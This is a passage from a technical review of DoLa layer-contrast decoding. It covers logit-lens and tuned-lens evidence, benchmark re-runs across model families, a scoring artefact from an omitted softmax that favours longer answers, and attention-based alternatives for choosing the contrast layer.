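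A more serious problem for DoLa is that right and wrong answers start to become likely at the same layer. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of correct and incorrect answers at every layer on TruthfulQA, in models from several families. Both probabilities stayed low through the early layers, then began to spike together. The researchers concluded that a contrast with early layers would be relatively uninformative. In DoLa's illustration, however, Seattle is likely all along and only Olympia becomes more likely. Individual questions may still behave this way, since the curves are averages, but that does not seem to be usual.

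When neither answer has appeared in the early readout yet, the contrast depends on very small probabilities. Suppose the final layer gives the correct answer 0.4 and a wrong one 0.3. If the early readout gives the correct answer 0.00003 and the wrong one 0.00001, the ratios of final to early probability are about 13,000 and 30,000, so the wrong answer scores higher. The plausibility constraint doesn't help, because it uses only the final layer's probabilities.

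Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put a figure on how late the answers appear. They selected answers to factual questions that the model gave with a probability of at least 0.95 (averaged over the answer's tokens), some right and some wrong. For the first token of each answer, they then found the layer from which it ranked first in every later readout. These are the average positions, as a percentage of the network's depth:

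| Model | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 89.2% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction-tuned | 98.2% | 98.2% |

Most groups had 500 answers, but the base models gave few confident wrong answers, so those groups had only 97 and 50. In Mistral-7B, the gap between the two highest logits stayed at or below 0.3 through layer 26 of 32, then grew to more than 4 within three layers. Wrong answers settled very slightly later than right ones in three of the four models, but the readouts for right and wrong answers otherwise changed in much the same way across layers. Huang and colleagues found no early sign in the readouts that a confident answer would be wrong.

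This is awkward for DoLa because if its rule picks layer 16 and the answer becomes readable at layer 27, the subtraction includes every change between those layers, whether the answer is true or false.

### Absent, or present but unreadable

A flat early readout may mean that the information hasn't reached that layer yet, or that it is there in a form the output head can't decode. The readout alone doesn't show which is true.

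A layer can encode a lot of information and still give a nearly uniform distribution when its vector is passed through the output head. Each logit is the dot product of that vector with one row of the head's matrix. If the vector is nearly at right angles to all the rows, every logit is close to zero and the softmax spreads the probability almost evenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an early layer that holds information about word positions in such directions.

 

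Huang and colleagues' data suggest that flat readouts can miss information in a layer. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a layer's vector as input, to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones in versions of Mistral-7B. At layer 16, where the readouts were still flat, the probes scored a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The layer therefore carried information related to whether the answer was right, but not necessarily the correct name. A probe could succeed just by detecting that a question concerns an obscure person, about whom the model is often wrong.

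The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an attempt to read such layers. It adds a translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, which converts the layer's vector before the output head reads it:

$$q_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts each translator to minimize the KL divergence between the final distribution and the tuned readout on ordinary text, while the model's own weights stay fixed. A translator could learn to undo a rotation of the layer's vector. For a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, each translator has about 16.8 million learned values.

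In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters and found it more reliable and less biased than the logit lens. They also found that the features that most influenced the tuned lens's predictions strongly influenced the model's own output, which is some evidence that those predictions don't come from the translators alone.

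The layer at which an answer appears depends on the method used to read the model. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model completes a phrase about the best of times with "worst". With the logit lens, the relevant activity is visible only at layers 9 to 11, and earlier layers look like noise. The tuned lens makes it visible six layers earlier.

The tuned lens may show an answer at an earlier layer than the one where the model forms it. Each translator is trained to match the final prediction, so it can use any clue that helps, including clues that the model turns into an answer only later, or never uses. A translator can only multiply and add, which limits how much of the later layers' work it can do, but it may still do some. The tuned lens also would not obviously fix DoLa, because its training pulls every early readout towards the final one, and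 DoLa needs the two to differ in a useful way.

### Guess, then refine

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to build a more general account, "guess-then-refine". They gave four models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and recorded the top-ranked token at each layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in the language, such as "the", compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced roughly 80% of these early guesses.

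The logit lens gives the opposite result on the same early layers, with rare tokens ranked highest. Gupta and colleagues think this is because the lens fails to decode those layers, and a noisy readout will usually favor a rare token since nearly all the tokens in a vocabulary are rare.

But the tuned lens could have a bias of its own. A translator that can extract nothing useful from a vector can still do fairly well by always predicting common words. To test for this, researchers retrained the translators after reducing the influence of "the" on training by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. This is decent evidence that the pattern isn't a simple training artefact, though the test covered only one word.

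On either account, subtracting the early layers' predictions doesn't help DoLa correct a factual error, such as naming Seattle as the capital of Washington State. Subtracting a prediction of "the" penalises a common word, and subtracting noise penalises arbitrary ones.

The middle layers are closer to what DoLa assumes, which is a layer with several plausible candidates and no settled choice. When the models answered multiple-choice questions, the valid options reached the top of the tuned lens's ranking within roughly the first half of the network, and their order kept changing after that. Gupta and colleagues supported this with an experiment that didn't rely on the lens. They took the internal vector from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. After an early insertion the model still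 answered with one of the letters A to D, but after a late one it answered "positive" or "negative". The lens predicted the point of change well in three models, but not in Llama3-8B. However, DoLa reads these layers without a translator, so it may miss the candidates even where they exist.

The same work shows why depth is a poor measure of how factual a token is. Determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20, which matches DoLa's original observation. But for correct answers three tokens long, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top at around layer 27 in Pythia-6.9B, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. All three tokens belong to the same fact, but the later ones reach the top at earlier layers because the tokens before them make them easy to guess.

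### When the last layers make the answer worse

DoLa's subtraction favors whatever the later layers add, so it helps only if those layers improve the answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) describe a task on which the later layers seem to make the answer worse. They asked models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, how many times a letter occurs in a word. The answer was always 1, 2 or 3, in equal proportions, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1".

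Probes could recover the correct count from the vector at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, even when the model answered wrongly. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information was lost before that point. Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers per model to track the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. The gap widened most in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention added about 9 percentage points to the gap and its feed-forward block added another 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the final feed-forward block added about 7.5 points, which was nearly all of the effect.

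They call this suppression, which may be too strong a word for part of the effect. They looked only at cases where the model answered wrongly, so the wrong answer had to be ahead by the final layer. The gap can also widen because the model becomes more confident. With two options whose logits are 1 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one, the gap in probability is 0.46. Doubling both logits raises it to 0.76, even though the correct answer's logit also rises. Better evidence of suppression comes from an intervention in Qwen2.5-3B. When they copied the output of one attention head in the final layer from a run on the original prompt into a run on an altered one, support for the original prompt's correct answer fell.

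If the last layers push a model towards "1", contrasting them with an earlier layer will tend to push it further towards that answer. The prompts were short, in English and about counting letters, so the results may not apply to longer prompts, other languages or factual recall.

### Readable is not the same as stored

An early readout shows the layer and text position at which a particular decoder first recovers the model's prediction, but not where the network stores the fact. Suppose that a feed-forward block at layer 8 retrieves the state capital while processing the word "Washington". Attention copies the result to the end of the sentence at layer 18, and at layer 25 it takes a form that the output head reads as "Olympia". A readout at the end of the sentence would show the answer arriving at layer 25, although the weights that store the fact are 17 layers lower and retrieved it at the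 word "Washington".

The layer numbers in that example are invented, but the divergence maps and late spikes don't rule out such a sequence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the logit lens as fundamentally correlational for this reason. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers and treats the results as a sign of what is decodable there, not of what causes the output. To find out where a fact is stored, researchers have to alter the network's internal states or weights and see whether the answer changes.

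## Benchmark tests of the layer choice

DoLa's layer choice could be useful even if the explanation for it is wrong. The best way to test its usefulness is to change only the premature layer, the bucket or the model. Chuang and colleagues ran several such comparisons, mostly in their appendices. Other researchers have since tried DoLa on newer models, in other languages and on a different type of network.

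### Fixed layers against the dynamic rule

DoLa-static subtracts the same layer at every token, so comparing it with ordinary DoLa isolates the divergence rule. For TruthfulQA, Chuang and colleagues chose the fixed layer on one half of the questions and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. In each pair of scores below, the first is for the fixed layer and the second for the dynamic rule:

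| Model | Fixed layers chosen | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30 and 30 | 34.5 / 32.2 | 68.3 / 63.8 | 40.0 / 32.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 38 and 38 | 33.0 / 28.9 | 66.9 / 64.9 | 38.4 / 34.8 |
| LLaMA-33B | 50 and 38 | 27.9 / 30.5 | 61.9 / 62.3 | 33.7 / 34.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 36 and 72 | 29.3 / 31.1 | 63.7 / 64.6 | 35.7 / 34.3 |

For the two smaller models, the fixed layer did better than the dynamic rule on every measure, and both halves of the data gave the same choice of layer, the highest even-numbered one below the last. For LLaMA-7B this was layer 30, which was also in the bucket that the dynamic rule searched, so the rule could have picked it at every token. But in the 2026 test by Sakai and colleagues, the rule picked layer 16, at the opposite end of the bucket, more than 80% of the time.

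On FACTOR, the fixed layer scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. The chosen layers were all between 2 and 10, even for the 80-layer model.

The dynamic rule did better on reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, it beat the fixed layer for all four models, by 0.2 to 1.9 points. On GSM8K it did better for three of the four. The exception was LLaMA-13B, which scored 19.5% with a fixed layer and 18.0% with the dynamic rule, although the paper describes the dynamic rule as consistently better on both benchmarks. The StrategyQA comparison is a little unfair to the fixed layer, because the researchers chose both the layer and the bucket on GSM8K, and a single layer tuned on arithmetic can lose more accuracy on a different task than a range of eight or ten layers can.

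Chuang and colleagues' main argument against a fixed layer is that the best one changes with the data. In two random samples of GSM8K training questions, the best layer for LLaMA-7B was 10 in one sample and 2 in the other, and using layer 10 on the second sample lowered the score. But each sample had only about 750 questions, and LLaMA-7B gets about 11% of such questions right, so chance alone would typically move its score by about one point between samples. If several low layers work about equally well, the best-scoring one will often change by chance. Whether the change came from the data or from chance, the result doesn't support the idea that facts enter at an identifiable point, because the best layer remains undetermined.

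### Random layers and the word embedding

A second test replaced the divergence rule with a random choice of layer. On FACTOR, LLaMA-13B's accuracy fell from 61.1% with ordinary decoding to 53.8% on news, and from 62.6% to 54.8% on Wikipedia. The two larger models lost between 1.5 and 5.0 points. LLaMA-7B gained 1.7 points on news and 1.0 on Wikipedia, so Chuang and colleagues' summary that random selection is worse than ordinary decoding doesn't hold for that model.

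The dynamic rule beat random choice in all eight comparisons, by 2.0 to 11.4 points. This is the paper's best evidence that the choice of layer matters. It does not show that the rule finds the layer just before a fact appears, because the rule could have won just by avoiding harmful layers. The paper also doesn't specify whether the random layers came from the chosen bucket or from the whole network. If they came from the whole network, much of the rule's advantage could come from restricting the choice to that bucket. Fixed layers as low as 2 and 4 did at least as well as the rule on this benchmark, which suggests that most of the rule's benefit came from using low layers.

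The third test always subtracted layer 0, the word embedding. This layer's readout doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, so it can't contain a plausible but wrong answer. Subtracting it still produced most of DoLa's gain on TruthfulQA. DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 score from 40.6 to 63.8, and subtracting layer 0 raised it to 61.7, which is 91% of that gain. For the other three models, the share was between 88% and 94%. The share was lower on MC3, at 67% to 84%, so the higher layers did add something on that measure.

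Chuang and colleagues point out that DoLa still scored higher, which it did on MC2 and MC3 for every model. But if DoLa works by removing a less factual guess, as they propose, then subtracting a readout that contains no guess should do very little, and the difference should be much larger than it was.

The tests also covered two models from outside the LLaMA family. MPT-7B, a 32-layer model from MosaicML, improved by 1.1 points on FACTOR's news set and 3.3 on Wikipedia, and its combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 26.6% to 46.0%. GPT-2 Medium, with 335 million parameters, got worse on every test. Its FACTOR accuracy fell from 41.0% to 22.2% on news and from 31.6% to 20.9% on Wikipedia.

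On the 2,994 Wikipedia examples, accuracy was 20.9%, too far below the 25% expected from random guessing to be chance. The contrast must have favoured the false sentences. Chuang and colleagues suspect that small models learn too few facts for their layers to differ much, but that can't fully explain the scores. If the two layers' predictions were nearly the same, subtracting one from the other would leave every sentence with a score close to zero, and accuracy should approach 25%.

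### The missing softmax

The largest gains in the 2023 paper are on MC2, and about half of the gain for LLaMA-7B depends on how the researchers computed the scores. Chuang and colleagues left out DoLa's final softmax for the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and only there, because the results were better without it. They disclosed this in an appendix, with these scores for LLaMA-7B:

| Method | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
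|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa with the softmax | 31.9 | 52.2 | 28.2 |
| DoLa without the softmax | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |

To see why this matters, consider how an evaluator scores a whole answer. With ordinary decoding, the score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. A log-probability is never positive, so each extra token can only lower the total. Without the softmax, DoLa instead adds up the raw contrast scores:

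$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{q_N(v_t)}{q_M(v_t)}$$

Here $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the tokens of the answer. Each term is positive when its token is more probable at the final layer than at the premature one, so an extra token can raise the total.

The effect is easiest to calculate when the premature readout is flat, as it often is in practice. Every token then has a premature probability of $1/V$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and the sum becomes:

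$$S = \log P_N(\text{answer}) + n \log V$$

The first term, $\log P_N(\text{answer})$, is the answer's ordinary score. The second is a length bonus of about 10.4 per token, since LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

Suppose a false answer has five tokens and an ordinary score of −9, while a true answer has eight tokens and a score of −12. Under ordinary decoding, the true answer gets only about 5% of their combined probability. Without the softmax, each token adds a bonus of $\log V$, so the false answer scores −9 + 51.9 = 42.9 and the true one −12 + 83.0 = 71.0. The true answer now gets practically all of the probability because it is three tokens longer. The bonus would favour a longer false answer just as strongly. With no plausibility threshold, the softmax subtracts $\log V$ at every token, which removes the bonus exactly and restores the ordinary scores of −9 and −12.

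Da Silva and colleagues tested whether length alone could produce the gains. They used no premature layer at all. At each token they shifted the final layer's logits so that the smallest was zero, added 20 to all of them and summed the results without a softmax. These are some of their MC2 scores:

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | No contrast, constant added |
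|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 40.6 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4 | 43.9 | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8 | 48.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 62.8 | 64.3 |

The value 20 was chosen because it gave the largest improvement, so the scores in the last column are somewhat inflated. Still, a model can score above 60 on MC2 without contrasting layers. This works because the right answer in TruthfulQA is often the longest.

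The same problem affects the embedding and fixed-layer comparisons, whose DoLa scores were computed without the softmax. Subtracting layer 0 recovers 91% of the MC2 gain, perhaps largely because doing so favors longer answers. MC1 is less affected. LLaMA-7B gains about 6 points on it with or without the softmax, so the missing step doesn't explain all of DoLa's improvement on that model.

The inflated scores may have carried over into later papers. *LayerCake* (2025), which proposes another layer-contrast method, lists an MC2 of 64.6 for DoLa on LLaMA3-8B. That is close to the 63.4 that Da Silva and colleagues got without the softmax and far from the 48.8 they got with it.

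### Ten models in seven families

Da Silva and colleagues went on to test DoLa, with the softmax, on ten models from seven families. They first tried four buckets for each model, using the plausibility threshold of 0.1 from the original paper. For the smaller models these were the bottom, middle and top halves of the network and all layers together, and for the larger ones they were the four quarters. They then took the best bucket and tried six thresholds from 0 to 0.9. The scores below, in percent, are for ordinary decoding and then for DoLa with the best settings:

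| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
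| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only Llama 1, the model family on which DoLa was developed, improved clearly on both TruthfulQA and FACTOR. Pythia improved on TruthfulQA but got worse on FACTOR. Most of the others barely changed, and both Qwen 2 models got worse on TruthfulQA.

The researchers reported the settings with the best score, which should favour DoLa, so the lack of improvement is fairly convincing. The search wasn't exhaustive, though, because a bucket that scored poorly at a threshold of 0.1 might have done better at a different one. The paper's appendix also gives different baselines from the main table for three of the ten models. For Qwen 2 7B, the appendix baseline is identical to DoLa's score with the bottom bucket, which looks like a copying mistake. With that baseline, DoLa's loss on this model would become a small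 gain.

The threshold mattered more than the bucket for Llama 1. Its MC1 score was 31.8% with no threshold and 25.5%, slightly below ordinary decoding, with a threshold of 0.1. This is probably because the threshold has a different effect when the text is fixed in advance. During generation, it stops the model from choosing an implausible token. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator has to score every token of the reference answer, including the implausible ones. Chuang and colleagues gave each implausible token a score of −1000, so low that the ranking would depend mainly on how many such tokens each answer contains.

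They report using a threshold of 0.1, but their TruthfulQA scores with the softmax (31.9, 52.2 and 28.2) almost exactly match those Da Silva and colleagues got with no threshold (31.8, 52.0 and 28.0). The published scores may therefore have come from a run without a threshold.

For Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo, letting the divergence rule choose from every layer gave the same three TruthfulQA scores, to four decimal places, as restricting it to the bottom half. The simplest explanation is that the rule never picked a layer from the top half when lower ones were available. For Mistral, moving the bucket from the bottom half to the top changed the MC1 score by only 0.1 points. This would be expected if the chosen readouts were nearly flat in both halves, since subtracting a flat readout doesn't change the softmax output.

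Where the choice of bucket mattered, a bad one could lower the score a lot. Qwen 2 72B scored 82.2% on FACTOR with ordinary decoding and 80.8% with the best bucket, but only 61.9% with the top quarter of its layers. Llama 1 7B scored 62.5% with the bottom half and 53.7% with the top half, against 58.5% without DoLa.

### The 2026 re-run

Sakai and colleagues got a more favourable result in July 2026, when they ran DoLa on ten models as a baseline for their own attention-based methods of choosing a layer. DoLa raised MC1 for all ten, including Mistral-7B (from 30.8% to 35.1%) and LLaMA-3.1-8B (from 31.6% to 35.6%). MC2 rose by about 8 points for these two models.

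The scoring may again explain the apparent contradiction with the 2025 study. Sakai and colleagues followed the original paper's evaluation protocol, and one of their statistics suggests that they also left out the softmax. With LLaMA-33B, DoLa's scores for different true answers to the same question had a standard deviation of 31.3. If a flat readout adds 10.4 per token, a three-token difference in length could produce a gap of that size. Ordinary log-probabilities of short answers would usually be closer together. This evidence is indirect, and their MC2 score of 56.5 for LLaMA-7B lies between the scores for the two versions in the original paper.

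This problem affects the FACTOR results less, and the two studies mostly agree on them. On the news set, the only one Da Silva and colleagues used, DoLa made no difference to Mistral-7B and added 0.3 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B. But on the Wikipedia set, Sakai and colleagues found gains of 4.0 and 3.5 points for the same two models, and 5.1 for LLaMA-3.2-3B. These are probably the best results for DoLa on newer models. They are weaker evidence for its layer rule, because the three attention-based rules scored within 0.2 points of it on Mistral-7B.

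Two models' scores fell. LLaMA-65B dropped from 72.1% to 70.4% on the Wikipedia set, whereas the original paper reported a rise from 72.2% to 72.4%. The later run stored the model's weights as 8-bit integers to save memory, which may account for some of the difference. Gemma-2-2B dropped from 52.4% to 40.4% on Wikipedia and from 67.7% to 46.5% on news. Its MC2 score on TruthfulQA also fell from 42.6 to 3.0 while its MC1 score rose, which is so unusual that a numerical error seems likely.

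### Other languages

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping*, tested DoLa on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The five models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Average accuracy across the languages was:

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 10.3% | 5.8% |
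| Baichuan 2 7B | 14.6% | 14.8% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 38.5% | 37.9% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 15.5% | 15.7% |

DoLa made almost no difference for four of the models and nearly halved DeepSeek's score. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch of languages. They used the logit lens on Mistral-7B while it solved the Chinese problems. Until the last few layers, the most likely tokens were English and the readouts contained hardly any Chinese tokens. They draw on an earlier theory that a model first works out the context, then forms a concept for the next word, and only at the end converts it into the language of the text.

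If so, an early readout gives DoLa little useful information. The tokens that pass the plausibility threshold are Chinese, but nearly all of the early probability is on English tokens. The contrast then depends on the tiny early probabilities of the Chinese tokens, and a large ratio between two of these may be meaningless.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because DoLa also lowered some models' scores in English. On three English reasoning benchmarks, LLaMA 3 8B's average fell from 44.6% to 41.3% and DeepSeek's from 17.1% to 10.6%. Mistral's average stayed at 36.9%, while Baichuan 2 and LLaMA 2 each gained 1.3 points. A language mismatch can't explain LLaMA 3's fall from 55.4% to 49.6% on GSM8K, where the questions and answers are both in English.

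Zhu and colleagues responded by skipping a few lower layers and running all the rest to get the weaker prediction, so that the model could still convert it into the right language. This raised Mistral's average on MGSM to 29.2% and LLaMA 3's to 42.7%. Yu and colleagues cited the finding in 2025 as one of their reasons for removing layers instead of stopping early.

### A different architecture

All the models so far are decoder-only transformers, in which a single stack of layers reads the prompt and writes the answer. T5 has two stacks, an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that then writes the output, using the encoder's result at every layer. Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, adapted DoLa to FLAN-T5, a version of T5 that Google trained to follow instructions. They applied the output head to every even-numbered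 decoder layer. Their formula added the contrast to the final logits instead of replacing them, so they tested a close variant of DoLa.

The benchmark measured whether models obeyed checkable instructions, such as ending with a certain phrase, and did not test their knowledge of facts. Accuracy rose from 20.4% to 22.9% for the smallest model, fell from 26.4% to 23.0% for the next size up, barely changed for the third, and fell from 28.8% to 25.3% for the largest.

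In one example, the prompt required the word "lacking", and the researchers tracked the word's rank at each layer of a 24-layer decoder. It was 192nd at layer 2, 5,585th at layer 8, 108th at layer 20, 180th at layer 22 and 5th at the final layer. The divergence from the final prediction was largest at layer 22, so the rule picked the highest candidate layer, whereas in LLaMA-7B it usually picked the lowest. The contrast with layer 22 moved "lacking" to first place, and the model followed the instruction.

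DoLa did harm in another case, where the prompt asked for a blog post that ended with "Naomi thanks you for reading." Without DoLa, the largest model wrote only that sentence, which counted as a success. With DoLa, it wrote something closer to a blog post but left the sentence out. Sun and colleagues think the required ending was already present in both the intermediate and the final layers, so the contrast left it largely unchanged while strengthening the ordinary prose that later layers had added. DoLa is supposed to make "Seattle" less likely relative to other text in the same way, because "Seattle" is likely at every layer, but here it did this to text the user wanted.

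### Is the dynamic rule more robust?

Chuang and colleagues defend the dynamic rule on practical grounds. It needs about a tenth as many validation runs as a search for the best fixed layer, which is useful when setting up DoLa for a new task, and they argue that it is less sensitive to the data. The dynamic rule also gave better answers on StrategyQA.

The second point is weaker. The demonstration used LLaMA-7B on GSM8K, where the dynamic rule came close to the best fixed layer in both samples. But LLaMA-7B is the only LLaMA model that DoLa made slightly worse on the GSM8K test set, and steady performance matters little when the method doesn't improve on ordinary decoding. On TruthfulQA, the fixed layer was perfectly stable between the two halves of the data for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, and it scored higher than the dynamic rule.

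The saving also depends on choosing the right bucket, which still requires labelled questions similar to the ones the model will face. The wrong bucket can lower a score by 20 points, and Qwen 2 72B and Llama 1 7B both had losses of this kind. Trying an extra fixed layer only adds one more run.

### From scoring answers to writing them

Most of these tests are multiple-choice, including all those used by Sakai and colleagues, who list this as a limitation. In a multiple-choice test, the model only scores answers it did not write, so an error at one token doesn't change the words that follow. When a model writes freely, a changed token becomes context for the rest of the text, so a small effect can grow into a different answer.

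DoLa can change the result of one kind of test without changing the other. A flat readout cannot change the text that greedy decoding produces, but it can add more than 10 points to MC2 in a multiple-choice test without the softmax. Multiple-choice tests also can't show whether a method makes the model repeat itself, refuse to answer or write longer text.

Yu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the multiple-choice and free-text versions of TruthfulQA. DoLa lowered MC2 from 58.6 to 56.7 and MC3 from 30.2 to 27.7. But it raised the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness in free text from 37.3% to 52.6%, because the answers became more informative, though less truthful. In two smaller Llama models, MC2 also fell while the combined free-text score rose.

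The layer contrast may not have caused that rise. This model's early readouts are nearly flat, so the contrast alone should leave greedy decoding unchanged. But Yu and colleagues also used DoLa's repetition penalty, and a flat readout makes the penalty surprisingly strong. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a token with a final probability of 0.5 gets a contrast score of about 11.1. The penalty divides this by 1.2, giving 9.2, which reduces the token's odds against a new word by a factor of about six. If the penalty also covers words in the prompt, and the prompt contains "I have no comment", as the standard TruthfulQA prompt does, the model will be less likely to refuse. Separating the two effects would require a test with an equally strong penalty and no contrast.

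Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, varied the layers directly in free text. Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 200 TruthfulQA questions, Sun tried seven settings and had a larger Llama model judge the answers. The scores are the share of answers that were both truthful and informative:

| Layers available for subtraction | Score |
|---|---|
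| None (ordinary greedy decoding) | 61.0% |
| 0–15 | 58.0% |
| 8–23 | 59.5% |
| 16–31 | 60.0% |
| Every fourth layer | 58.5% |
| Layer 8 only | 60.0% |
| Layer 16 only | 60.0% |
| Layer 24 only | 58.0% |

Every setting scored two to six answers below ordinary decoding. With so few questions, the results are compatible with a small loss or no effect. They also come from Sun's own implementation, because the official code didn't support this model, and the scores depend heavily on the judge. GPT-6 Astra passed 39.4% of the ordinary answers to all 817 questions, while the Llama judge passed 61.1%. Sun did not have a second judge score the DoLa answers. Still, an improvement of the size reported in 2023 would have meant at least 24 extra good answers out of 200, and none of the seven layer choices produced any.

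## Other ways to choose or avoid the premature layer

DoLa's rule tends to pick a layer at the edge of the bucket, and the readout of the layer it picks is often almost flat. Researchers have tried to fix both faults. Some replacements choose the layer by a different signal or learn when to use the contrast. Others combine several layers, build the weaker prediction differently, or drop the contrast and decode from a layer just below the last. All of them still have settings to tune, usually on labelled questions.

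### Choosing the layer by attention

Sakai and colleagues kept everything in DoLa except the signal that picks the layer. Their rules use attention weights. Averaging these over all the heads in layer $l$ gives a distribution $a^l$ over the current and earlier tokens. The three rules are:

$$l_{\text{divergence}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{J}} \text{JSD}(a^N, a^l), \qquad l_{\text{widest}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{J}} H(a^l), \qquad l_{\text{narrowest}} = \arg\min_{l \in \mathcal{J}} H(a^l)$$

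Here $H$ is the entropy, $-\sum_i a_i \log a_i$. If a layer attends equally to four tokens, its entropy is 1.39. If it gives one of them 97% of the weight and the others 1% each, its entropy is 0.17. The divergence rule picks the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's. Of the other two rules, one picks the layer with the most spread-out attention and the other picks the layer with the most concentrated attention.

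These are the MC2 and MC3 scores on TruthfulQA for five of the ten models:

| Model | DoLa | Attention divergence | Widest attention | Narrowest attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 56.5 / 30.5 | 56.2 / 29.3 | 55.4 / 28.8 | 62.8 / 36.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 59.0 / 32.9 | 61.5 / 36.0 | 60.4 / 35.4 | 60.7 / 34.2 |
| Phi-2 | 55.5 / 30.3 | 55.1 / 28.2 | 53.3 / 28.7 | 59.5 / 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.3 / 29.9 | 56.4 / 30.1 | 56.3 / 29.9 | 56.3 / 29.9 |
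| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 57.4 / 30.6 | 57.5 / 30.6 | 57.4 / 30.6 | 57.4 / 30.5 |

The narrowest-attention rule helped LLaMA-7B and Phi-2 most, although MC1 fell from 34.6 to 33.4 for LLaMA-7B and from 33.4 to 29.3 for Phi-2. Attention may not be the reason for the gains, because a rule that just favours later layers might do as well. In LLaMA-7B, the narrowest-attention rule spread its choices over layers 22 to 30, while DoLa mostly chose layer 16. Chuang and colleagues had already found that always subtracting layer 30 beat DoLa on this model.

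The results for Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B count more strongly against the idea of finding the right layer. For both models, validation selected the top half of the network for the attention-divergence rule and the bottom half for the other two rules and DoLa. The scores were still almost the same, probably because the readouts are nearly flat in both halves.

Sakai and colleagues also applied the narrowest-attention rule to single attention heads. In LLaMA-7B, using head 6 alone raised MC3 to 38.4, compared with 36.8 for the average of all 32 heads. When they tested every head on five random sets of 100 questions, head 6 came first in three of them. This is some evidence of a stable effect, but all the questions came from TruthfulQA. The result is also hard to interpret, because "head 6" means the sixth head in every candidate layer, and ordinary training doesn't tie the sixth head of one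 layer to the sixth head of the next.

Two rules can have similar average scores but succeed on different questions. In LLaMA-33B, DoLa and the widest-attention rule scored 57.7 and 57.8 on MC2. On MC1, however, the model answered 111 of the 817 questions correctly only with DoLa and 87 only with the attention rule, so changing the rule changed the result for about a quarter of the questions.

The bucket of candidate layers still has to be chosen, which is easy to overlook. Sakai and colleagues selected it by validation for each combination of rule, model and benchmark, and they list this as a limitation.

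### Choosing by entropy and extending the last layers

DoLa relies on the final layer twice, as the prediction to trust and as the reference point for picking the other layer. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, tried to reduce both kinds of dependence. Their selection rule uses only the entropy of each early readout $q_j$:

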